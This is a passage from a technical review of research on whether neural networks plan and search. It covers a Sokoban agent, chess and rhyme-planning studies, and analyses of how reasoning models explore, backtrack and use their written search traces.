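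Its playing strength doesn't confirm that reading, though. Jenner and colleagues note that this network resembles Leela in architecture and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too. The version of Leela they studied was trained similarly, by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run. Training of this kind rewards a network for matching the search results, however it computes them. The network could learn rules for most positions and still look a few moves ahead when pieces are about to be captured.

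### A Sokoban network, step by step

The answer is clearer for Sokoban, a game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both studied recurrent networks of the same design. Each network has three layers, runs them three times before every move, and keeps its activations from one move to the next. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it was given no simulator of the game or planning program. The version Taufeeque et al. analysed earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 with every step.

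The network stores its plan in a form that people can read almost directly. Its activations form 96 grids, called channels, that match the board's layout. In a "box-right" channel, a strong activation on a square means the network will later push a box right from that square. Other channels do the same for the other directions and for the player's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 59 such path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

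In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 5. The network first activates the box-right channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, from which one more push would reach the target. Small sets of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then extend the plan forward from square 1 to square 2 and backward from square 4 to square 3, which completes it. These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of the rules of the game. Separate kernels allow turns, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

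Walls produce negative activations. If there were a wall on square 3, the same kernels that extend plans would carry its negative value back along the path, to square 2 and then to square 1. The plan to push right would weaken, and a plan to push the box down and around the wall could take its place.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a larger level. Working backwards from the target, the network extended a path to a square where it could continue up or turn. The path continued up, hit a wall, turned right and hit another wall. The negative activation then travelled back to the junction, and the other branch grew stronger and joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention in cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened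 next to a negative activation. The intervention prevented the weakening 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves. It did so 49% of the time in the channels for imminent moves, possibly because negative activations also have other functions there.

When two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. A slightly stronger route soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

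Bush and colleagues tested the causal effect over whole levels. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network would normally take the short one. Their probes had identified a direction in activation space for "the player will never step here" and others for stepping onto a square from a particular side. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and a stepping direction to the first square of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layout, compared with about 30% when they added random directions of similar size. Redirecting a box instead of the player was less reliable, succeeding in 56% to 81% of cases, but still worked much more often than adding random directions.

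They also gave the network extra time to compute by forcing it to stand still for the first five steps of a level. The plan that the probes read from its activations became steadily more accurate during those steps. Early in training, the extra time helped little, and the benefit grew alongside the network's representation of plans. In an earlier study that Taufeeque and colleagues cite, the network often paused before acting without being forced to, and its plan changed faster during the pauses.

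This network passes all four tests. It represents future pushes, editing those representations changes its behaviour, alternative routes compete, and an obstacle at the far end of a path makes the network abandon that path. Bush and colleagues supported comparison and revision only with illustrative examples. Taufeeque and colleagues then identified weights that carry out both processes, and found the main components again in four separately trained networks.

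Training penalizes each step, which should favor short paths, but the network's path channels don't record length. The network usually finds the shortest path anyway, because plans grow at a fixed speed and short ones connect first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both plans already built to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer route, because its last stretch produced a stronger activation.

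The researchers regard the network as the first clear example of an agent that is a mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, with a learned objective that differs harmlessly from its training reward. The evidence for the search is stronger than the evidence for the objective. The same activations serve as both the plan and its score, and the researchers claim only that these activations resemble a value function. They also leave some of the network's behaviour unexplained, such as how it decides to switch from one box to another.

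### Rhymes that a language model chooses early

Much of the work on language models concerns rhyming couplets, because the end of the second line depends on a word in the first. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have selected a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have selected "rabbit" before starting the line.

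To find out, the researchers trained an auxiliary network to break the model's activations down into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. The new lines often made sense, with earlier words that prepared for the new ending. In the carrot poem, the same intervention at other positions had no effect on the final word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or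 because the model doesn't always plan.

So the model represents a future word, and that representation affects what it writes. This is a kind of planning, but it doesn't require search. "Grab it" could activate words that rhyme with it, "carrot" could strengthen the ones related to rabbits, and the model could then write towards the strongest candidate. A search would have to examine where a candidate leads. For example, it might try "habit" as the ending, find no sensible line that reaches it, and switch to "rabbit" for that reason. The two candidates active at the line break hint that the model compares them, but the experiments don't show it testing a candidate in this way or revising its choice.

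Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words in between. Their simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". They tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Switching off the features for words like "accountant" made the successful models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five made the unsuccessful ones much better at it. The same models did little planning in couplets. The larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but it didn't shape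 the words before it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) finds that even forward planning at the line break is uncommon in open models. Ma and Rui studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word well. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in any other model, even where the probe had predicted the rhyme well, because those models still read the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

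Even the result for Gemma is weaker than the one for Claude. Ma and Rui measured whether the new line followed a different rhyme sound, which comes from a word already in the prompt. Five attention heads that read that word at the line break account for about 90% of the effect. A model could copy the sound "-ight" to the line break and choose between "night" and "light" only at the end of the new line.

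*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results from tests of 23 open models with one to 32 billion weights. It found evidence that the rhyme is available at the end of the first line and influences the words of the second. It also reports that steering can change the answer a model is about to give to a question, for instance to or from "whale". By contrast, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied Anthropic's kind of intervention to small open models and found that intervening at the line break had no effect in any case. Its method detects a plan only through features that produce a rhyming word, so it could miss a plan in another form. The models were also far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is thought to be, and the auxiliary networks were much narrower.

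### Search or pattern recognition?

| Network and task | Representation | Causal effect | Comparison | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network, Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leela, chess puzzles | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not isolated |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes | Yes | Two candidates active, no trial seen | Not shown |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
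| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Yes, at least the rhyme sound | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

Leela might produce the chess results by recognising patterns, without looking ahead. Strong human players recognise thousands of tactical patterns, and "give up the knight, then mate with the rook" could be one of them. The rook's square is part of that pattern, so a network that only recognised the pattern would also have important activations there, and a probe could find them. Cruz's finding that different heads handle different kinds of position fits this explanation. He also finds that the same heads respond to similar sequences early and late in a line. He takes this as evidence of a more general mechanism, but accepts that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He proposes testing the network on unfamiliar positions or on chess with slightly different rules.

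Tests of this kind exist for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found plans forming in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. Taufeeque and colleagues took a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards and strengthened the weights that maintain and extend its plans. It then solved a 40 × 40 level that it had failed before. Memorised positions would not explain this result, or why plans improve while the network makes no moves.

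But the Sokoban search also consists of pattern recognition. An extension kernel and the rule that makes walls negative each respond to a pattern on a few neighbouring squares. They amount to a search because the network applies them repeatedly to its own intermediate results, so a dead end several squares away can change the first move. The useful question is whether a network combines its learned patterns in this way or uses them to go straight from the position to the answer.

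Recurrence makes such repetition easy, and looped language models are also recurrent. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs are also non-recurrent, but they explore all branches at once, so they never commit to a plan that they might need to revise.

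The clearest examples are all small networks trained on a single puzzle, and the one that passes every test is recurrent. The Sokoban network was also unusually easy to interpret, because its activations have the same layout as the board, so a researcher can look for a planned push on the square where it will happen. A language model's activations have no such layout. A search over the steps of a proof could also involve candidates that no single word describes, and the tools that found the planned rhyme "rabbit" would probably miss such a search.

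## How do reasoning models search in text, and when does it help?

A written search is easier to study than one hidden in activations, because anyone can read the candidates. But a trace for a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, often with no indication of which earlier point the model has returned to. So researchers convert traces into trees before measuring them.

### From a trace to a tree

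Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, use the Game of 24, which is Countdown with the target fixed at 24. In one puzzle the numbers are 3, 11, 11 and 12, and three models all answer (3 − 11/11) × 12. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes straight to this solution and stops. xAI's Grok 3 Mini also goes straight to it, but checks it before answering. DeepSeek-R1 tries other combinations first. A simplified tree of its attempts looks like this:

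```
3, 11, 11, 12
  11 + 11 = 22
    22 - 3 = 19
      19 + 12 = 31     wrong
    12 / 3 = 4
      22 + 4 = 26      wrong
  11 / 11 = 1
    3 - 1 = 2
      2 × 12 = 24      right
```

Each line is a node that holds a partial solution, and each indented line depends on the one above it. The tree doesn't record the order in which the model visited the nodes, so ReJump stores that separately, as a list of moves. Each move is a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. Verification and backtracking both return to an earlier node, but verification only checks it.

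Zeng and colleagues compute six measures from the tree and the moves:

- Solution count is the number of end points in the tree, here 3.
- Jump distance is the average number of edges between one attempted solution and the next. From 31 to 26 it is 4 edges, and from 26 to 24 it is 6, so the average is 5.
- Success rate is the share of attempted solutions that are right, here one third.
- Verification rate is the share of moves that are checks.
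- Overthinking rate is the share of attempted solutions that come after the first right one, here zero.
- Forgetting rate is the share of traces in which the model works out the same end point again as if it were new.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, builds the trees. On 82 Game of 24 traces with known trees, its trees scored about 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to the known ones. Those traces were unusually clean, because Gemini had written them from the known trees and people had corrected them. On real traces for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, human inspectors accepted about 80% of the trees, so small measured differences between models are unreliable.

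Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, build their trees differently. A language model first condenses the trace into a short sketch of numbered steps. Software then cuts the trace into "thoughts" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The language model matches each thought to steps in the sketch and labels it as a continuation, an exploration, a backtrack or a verification. If the eighth thought starts again at step 1 and runs to step 3, it becomes a new branch of three nodes from the root. Depth in this tree therefore means progress through the solution, so the method can be used on problems with no natural tree of moves.

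### Which shapes go with right answers?

Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 answers, half right and half wrong, from each of five reasoning models on each of four benchmarks. They could predict whether an answer was right from the length of its trace alone with an average accuracy of 67–72%, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that received the tree instead reached 71–77%. The tree helped most on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, where length predicted correctness poorly. On programming problems it added less than two percentage points.

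To find out what the network was responding to, they extracted the parts of each tree that most influenced its predictions for wrong answers. Four patterns recurred, which included both too much branching and too little. Some trees had too many branches at one node, and some had too many thoughts on a single step. Others ran in an almost straight line to a much deeper step, or skipped several steps without any analysis.

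Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on their six measures to predict whether a trace would end with a right answer. On MATH-500 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common outcome, and it relied almost entirely on the success rate. This is close to circular, since a trace in which most attempted solutions are right will usually end with a right answer. The result on the Game of 24 is more informative. The classifier was right 80% of the time, against a baseline of 68%, and jump distance mattered as well as the success rate, with models doing better when their successive attempts were less alike.

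They then used this finding to choose between answers, sampling three responses to each puzzle and keeping the one with the largest jump distance. Alibaba's QwQ-32B solved 82% of the puzzles this way, compared with 76% when they took the most common of the three answers. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus improved from 77% to 84%. The Game of 24 doesn't require this method, because a line of arithmetic can check an answer, but the results support the link between varied attempts and success. Jiang and colleagues did something similar on hard programming problems, choosing among ten candidates by the shape of their trees. For one model, their choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 57% when they picked the shortest answer.

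A reasoning tree's structure leaves a lot unexplained about whether the reasoning is sound. Jiang and colleagues found well-shaped trees that contained a misread question or an arithmetic error, and right answers that came from guessing or from trying every case. Shape also varies with the task. Trees for mathematics descend through repeated backtracking, while trees for code have wide parallel branches with few checks. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025), which analyses traces as clouds of points instead of trees, reports that more intricate traces tend to reach the right solution earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for tidy reasoning. No single amount of branching seems to be best for all problems.

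### Traces beside textbook search

A textbook depth-first search follows one line to its end, returns to the most recent choice with an untried option, and continues from there. It keeps the open choices in a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest item. A breadth-first search keeps them in a queue and takes the oldest first. Either can keep a list of visited states to avoid repeating work. On a finite problem, both eventually find a solution if one exists.

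Traces look more like depth-first search, because a model usually finishes one attempt before starting another, but the resemblance is loose. In a complete depth-first search of a four-number puzzle, three out of four moves go from one end point to its neighbour, and the average jump distance is about 2.5. Zeng and colleagues measured averages of 4.1 for QwQ-32B and 3.4 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. These models go back further than a complete depth-first search does and leave many nearby options untried. Skipping those options can be sensible. For example, when the target is 24 and the remaining numbers are 22 and 4, there is no reason to write out all four operations.

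Going back further is harder to defend if the model loses track of where it has been. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a goal and contains no unnecessary states. They argue that reasoning models wander instead, and that easy tests hide this. Suppose a model explores a tree of yes-or-no choices with depth *d* and *m* solutions. At each choice it overlooks one of the two branches with probability 1 − *q*. Its chance of finding a solution is then

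1 − (1 − *q*<sup>*d*−1</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, the model succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at depth 5, 77% of the time at depth 20 and 15% of the time at depth 40. Someone who tested it only on shallow problems would conclude that it searches almost perfectly. (The formula assumes that missing one solution doesn't make missing another more likely, which is optimistic when solutions share a branch.)

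To check real traces, Lu and colleagues gave models eight well-defined tasks and required them to write each step in a fixed format that a program could read. In a Game of 24 puzzle with 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, although it eventually gave a correct answer. On the same puzzle, QwQ-32B alternated between two ideas about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Other models backtracked to the wrong place or kept using numbers that an earlier step had replaced. Lu and colleagues attribute such errors to the lack of a stack or a list of visited states. A model has only its own text to keep track of the search, and it tends to detect repetition only when the earlier attempt is recent.

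These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, so the researchers also asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated items. The share of orderings that the models found fell as the lists grew. It fell sooner for small models, but it also fell for OpenAI's o3, the strongest reasoning model in the group. Listing every solution is harder than finding one, and an unfamiliar format may itself cause errors. But Zeng and colleagues found similar lapses without prescribing a format. All five of their models sometimes reworked an end point they had already reached.

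### Promising lines dropped early

A model can also fail by abandoning a good line of reasoning too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and changed approach 418% more often. The same models switch more on harder problems, where they would make more mistakes anyway, so these figures don't show that changing approach causes errors.

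Wang and colleagues tested whether the abandoned lines of thought would have worked. They split each wrong answer into its separate lines and gave each line to two other reasoning models, together with the problem and the correct answer. They counted a line as correct if either model reported full confidence that it could lead to that answer. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote in its first 411 tokens that two equations described ellipses, which was enough to solve the problem. It then tried 24 other lines over another 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

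They turn this into a score, the share of a wrong answer's tokens that come after the first correct line:

1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946.

A wrong answer scores zero if it contains no correct line of reasoning, since the model had no promising approach to abandon. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.37 on the AIME problems and 0.65 on the hardest MATH-500 problems.

The judges found at least one correct line in more than 70% of wrong answers, but their mistakes could have inflated that figure. In a test on 90 lines with known outcomes, they accepted about 18% of the wrong ones. If those errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one line in an answer with ten wrong lines. The ellipse example is convincing, but the share of failures with this cause remains uncertain.

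An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively", so that the model would pursue each approach longer. They report that QwQ-32B-Preview became more accurate on all the test sets without retraining. At least for that model, some of the switching between approaches reduced accuracy.

### One long search or many short attempts?

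*Stream of Search* was an early demonstration that a language model can learn to search in its own text. In it, a model trained on written searches beat one trained on clean solutions. But a written search is many times longer than a clean solution, so the same compute could have produced several attempts from the model trained on clean solutions.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking and direct models at equal compute. They trained small transformers from scratch, with 17 million weights for Countdown and 38 million for hard 9 × 9 Sudoku. For each game, the backtracking model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, while the direct model learned from only the correct paths in those records. The search program solved 57% of 500,000 Countdown puzzles, so the direct model had only those 285,000 solutions to learn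 from.

At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote *n* separate solutions, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right (best-of-*n*). The researchers compared the two models at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. One long text takes more computation than many short ones with the same total length, because each new token attends to all the tokens before it. By their formula, one text of 4,096 tokens takes the Countdown model roughly 40% more computation than sixteen texts of 256.

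On 200 new Countdown puzzles, the direct model won at every budget. On Sudoku, the backtracking model won.

The quality of the searches that the models imitated is part of the explanation. The Countdown search program was mediocre, and the backtracking model learned to search the same way, making many mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made many. The direct model was not trained on those searches, and it needed no more than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. Increasing the number of weights from 3 million to 144 million improved the direct model but not the backtracking model, which was already close to the limit set by its training data. The Sudoku program solved about 98% of its puzzles, so that limit was much higher for Sudoku, and larger backtracking models did improve.

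The other part is depth, because restarting after an error wastes far more work on long problems than on short ones. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. A solver that got each step right 90% of the time and had to start again after every failed attempt would need, on average, about 4 steps to complete a three-step problem and about 9,700 to complete a fifty-step one. If it noticed each error at once and redid only that step, it would need about 3 steps for the short problem and 56 for the long one.

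Qin and colleagues tested this by changing the depth of each game. They made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, so that the model had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. This shrank the direct model's lead and in some cases reversed it. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which shrank the backtracking model's lead in the version with 38 million weights. The results for a smaller version were unclear.

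### Writing less and computing more

Qin and colleagues also suspected that detailed search records teach a model to write down work it could do silently. They trained another Countdown model on shortened records that left out the last intermediate step of each branch. When two numbers remained, the model had to see for itself whether an operation would reach the target. It did about as well as the direct model with best-of-*n*. With the largest budget it solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original backtracking model. (Qin and colleagues describe its solved puzzles as a superset of the original's, but their own table has 19 that only the original solved.)

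The researchers conclude that training on explicit traces can discourage implicit reasoning. The experiment shows that the omitted step was unnecessary and that writing it was wasteful. It is less certain that the original model had lost an ability, because shorter branches also leave room for more branches in 4,096 tokens, and that alone could explain the gain. The researchers also didn't look at the activations to see how the new model handled the missing step. Two numbers allow only a few operations, so either a small unwritten search or a learned rule would be enough.

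Changing the style of search helped less. A model trained on a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies beat the original backtracking model but not the direct one.

Reinforcement learning had a larger effect. Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models on the same puzzles, now with a reward for correct solutions. Because only the result counted, the backtracking model no longer had to reproduce the detours of the program it had learned from. Its success rate rose to nearly 70% at the largest budget, well above the program's 57%, and its pattern of mistakes became less like the program's.

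The direct model also improved, solving a little over 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt. But it could already solve these puzzles within 64 attempts before the additional training. Reinforcement learning also made its attempts much more alike, so best-of-*n* sampling, which depends on variety, now helped little. The backtracking model, by contrast, improved at every budget. Both models are tiny and were trained on only one game, so the size of these effects may not carry over to models trained on most of the web.

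### Learning when to turn back

The fifty-step calculation assumed a solver that notices its errors immediately. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) examined whether training on search records produces such a solver. They distinguished the current state of a search, which is the choices now in force and what follows from them, from its history, which is everything the solver did on the way, including abandoned branches. Two searches that reach the same state by different routes have the same ways forward, so the decision to continue or turn back should depend only on the state.

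Their example is a small 3-SAT problem, in which the solver must make each of three variables true or false so that every clause holds. The clauses are:

- *v*₁ or *v*₂ or *v*₃
- not *v*₁ or not *v*₂
- not *v*₁ or *v*₂ or not *v*₃
- *v*₁ or not *v*₂ or not *v*₃

The solver first makes *v*₁ true. By the second clause, *v*₂ must then be false. No clause is violated, so the right decision is to continue. Next it makes *v*₃ true, which violates the third clause, so the right decision is to go back. It makes *v*₃ false instead, and all four clauses hold. A solver that drew every available consequence would have set *v*₃ to false at once, but the wrong choice makes the conflict visible. The solver could have reached the same assignment by setting *v*₂ to false before choosing a value for *v*₁, and its decisions from there should have been the same.

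A transformer that learns from complete search records can use the whole history, but the relevant facts may be scattered across the trace. Phua and colleagues found that this is one source of error. To decide whether it has finished with a node that has *k* children, for example, a model has to find *k* separate visits. If it finds each one 99% of the time, it gets the whole check right 96% of the time with 4 children but only 53% of the time with 64. In their experiments, accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the number of children grew, and restating the visited children at the current step fixed the problem.

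Restating the state didn't fix the other error, which they call history entanglement. Even when the full current state was written out, the model's decision depended on the path that led there. Certain histories tend to go with certain decisions in the training data, so a model can predict that data well by using the correlation, but it then makes different decisions in identical states. The rule itself is easy to learn, since a very small network that received only the state learned it almost perfectly.

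A fixed limit on attention lets the transformer attend only to the original problem and the current state at each decision. Earlier decisions can no longer affect the calculation, so the transformer has to make the same decision whenever the state is the same. Of the interventions compared on complete search records, only this one restored decisions based on the state.

These transformers had about six million weights and relied on a conventional program to work out the consequences of every choice and expose each contradiction. The network only had to react to what the program found. Phua and colleagues leave open the harder problem of recognising a dead end before any contradiction appears, which requires looking ahead. They suggest that large pretrained models may also be prone to history entanglement when they search over their own reasoning, but they haven't shown it.

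Their result complicates the usual argument for long traces, which is that text gives a model a memory. A model with no record of its failures will repeat them, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, but the same record can make the model misjudge its current position. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), the model can write a command to backtrack, and the surrounding software then deletes the failed branch from the text. Because deletion alone can lead the model to repeat its mistake, the software can also insert a short note on what was tried and why it failed.

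### What happens without "Wait"?

If much of a trace is repetition, removing it should do little harm. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) proposes preventing the model from generating words that signal reflection, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The researchers ran QwQ-32B 32 times on a mathematics competition and chose 15 such words that appeared frequently.

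The developers of the reasoning model Skywork-R1V3 applied the same idea and published the cost in the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025):

| Mode | Average tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal reasoning | 1,272 | 76.0% |
| Reflective words blocked | 1,040 | 74.1% |
| No reasoning before the answer | 263 | 68.9% |

Blocking the words shortened the output by 232 tokens, or 18%, and lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The report presents this as a good balance between speed and accuracy. But on these figures, the reflective part of the trace contributed about as much to accuracy per token as the rest of the reasoning did, at about 0.8 points per hundred tokens compared with 0.7.

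A model that cannot write "Wait" can still check a result or start a new approach in other words, and the modest saving in tokens suggests that it often does. The experiment removes the most recognisable signs of backtracking but not necessarily the backtracking itself, so the small loss does not show that search is useless. The loss is also an average over all the questions in a test, including easy ones, where a second check of a right answer only adds tokens, and hard ones, where a second check may be the only reason the model recovers.

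### When written search pays for itself

Search is worth writing out when first attempts often fail and another attempt has a real chance of succeeding. Zeng and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with ordinary models from the same families, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, on the Game of 24. Each attempt within a trace was about as likely to succeed in the reasoning models as in the ordinary ones. The reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts and varied them more.

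More attempts help less on problems with one or two natural routes. Zeng and colleagues also trained two small models by RLVR and measured their traces during training. The model trained on the Game of 24 made larger jumps between attempts over time, while the model trained on mathematics problems made smaller jumps and got more of its attempts right. Neither reward depended on the style of search. A limit of 2,048 tokens may have discouraged long explorations in both models, but the jumps still grew in one and shrank in the other.

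Written search also has an advantage when a solver can identify a bad move only after making it. Beresnev and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model moves through a graph and is shown only the exits from its current position. They trained a model with 600 million weights on 300 examples. Including failed branches and returns in the training raised its success rate by 72.7 percentage points over training on correct paths alone. Planning couldn't have replaced those returns, because the prompt didn't contain the necessary information. On small Sudokus and a block-stacking puzzle, where the model had all the information from the start, the gains were 13 to 27 points. The results show that models can learn to recover from failure, but the study didn't test whether one long search works better than sampling many direct attempts with the same amount of computation.

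The main alternative to searching in text is sampling many short attempts, which depends on having a way to pick out the right one. In the Countdown experiments, a program picked out the correct answers. When Qin and colleagues instead took the direct model's most common answer, its accuracy fell to roughly that of a single attempt, though voting is at a particular disadvantage in Countdown because the puzzles often have several correct solutions. Programmers with good tests, or mathematicians whose proofs a computer can check, can sample in parallel and discard the failures, at least while the problem is short enough for a complete attempt to succeed occasionally. There is usually no such program for a long argument in ordinary language, so a model that searches in writing has to judge for itself which lines of reasoning have failed.

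## Does the written search decide the answer?

A trace can contain candidates, checks and returns to earlier steps and still have little influence on the answer. There are three possibilities. The answer may depend on the text. The text may accurately describe computation in the network's activations, but the answer would have been the same without it. Or the text may neither affect the answer nor reflect how the model reached it.

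To find out whether the written search decides the answer, researchers have to change the text or look at the activations behind it. Suppose a model working on the 65 puzzle has written 55 + 36 = 91 and 91 − 7 = 84, and an experimenter changes the 84 to 86 before the model continues. If the model then writes 86 − 19 = 67, its next step depends on the text. If it writes 65 anyway, it got the number from somewhere else. The experimenter could also stop the model before its first line and ask for the answer. If the model gives the right equation, it didn't need the lines that would have followed. Those lines might still be an accurate record of the model's internal computation, and one sign of this would be the text changing course when the activations do.

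### A board game with a visible search

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models use the searches they write. The models played four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chess would have been less suitable because training data includes so many chess games that models may recall good moves instead of searching for them.

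Each pair of 27 language models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Many companies release only summaries of their models' traces, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B counts as two models because it played at two settings for how much it reasons. The 14 models produced 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

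GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves that the model had explicitly considered. For example, a model might propose row 2, column 4, mention two possible replies by the opponent, and then mention row 0, column 3 without looking further. That gives a tree with two moves at depth 1 and two replies at depth 2. To check the method, a person made trees from 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's trees scored 0.956 out of 1 for similarity to the handmade ones and had the right maximum depth in 98.6% of cases.

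The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. In earlier research on the same game, human players looked an estimated 4 to 6 moves ahead, and experts looked further. The comparison is rough because the earlier researchers had to infer depth from the moves people chose.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. The advantage seems to come from breadth, which is the number of first moves a model considers. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, only breadth had a detectable effect, although 14 models are too few to rule out a small effect of depth.

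### Which part of the tree predicts the move?

A player who uses a search tree judges a first move by the positions it leads to. To test whether language models do this, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. All four score a position *s* with the same formula, *h*(*s*). The formula is a weighted sum of how close each player's pieces are to the centre and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours each player has. The weights are fitted to each language model's choices.

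The full-tree rule carries scores back from the ends of the tree to the first moves:

- *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) if the trace looks no further than *s*;
- *V*(*s*) = the largest *V*(*s*′) among the next positions *s*′ in the tree, if the language model is to move at *s*;
- *V*(*s*) = the smallest *V*(*s*′) among them, if the opponent is to move at *s*.

The myopic rule ignores everything below the first moves and sets *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) for each of them. The discount rule mixes the two:

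*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ × (the largest or smallest *V*(*s*′), as above).

It is the full-tree rule at γ = 1 and the myopic rule at γ = 0. The no-tree rule scores every legal move with *h*, without using the trace. Each rule then gives a move a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*V*</sup>.

Suppose a trace considers moves A and B. The position after A scores 3, and the trace includes two replies, which lead to positions scoring −2 and 1. The position after B scores 2, and the trace includes no replies to it. Under the full-tree rule, the opponent chooses the stronger reply, so A is worth −2 and B gets a probability of 98%. The myopic rule compares 3 with 2 and gives A a probability of 73%. With γ = 0.5, the discount rule values A at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 and gives B a probability of 82%.

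The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier research on people, by contrast, a rule that used the tree predicted moves better.

The no-tree rule did worse than the myopic one, so the candidate moves listed in a trace help predict the model's move. They help most for models that consider only a few moves, because choosing which moves to consider is most of the decision.

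The scoring formula came from research on people, so it might have favoured the myopic rule. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general formula. The myopic rule again beat the full-tree rule for every model, and γ was zero for 10 of the 13. γ was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so these models may give deeper positions some weight.

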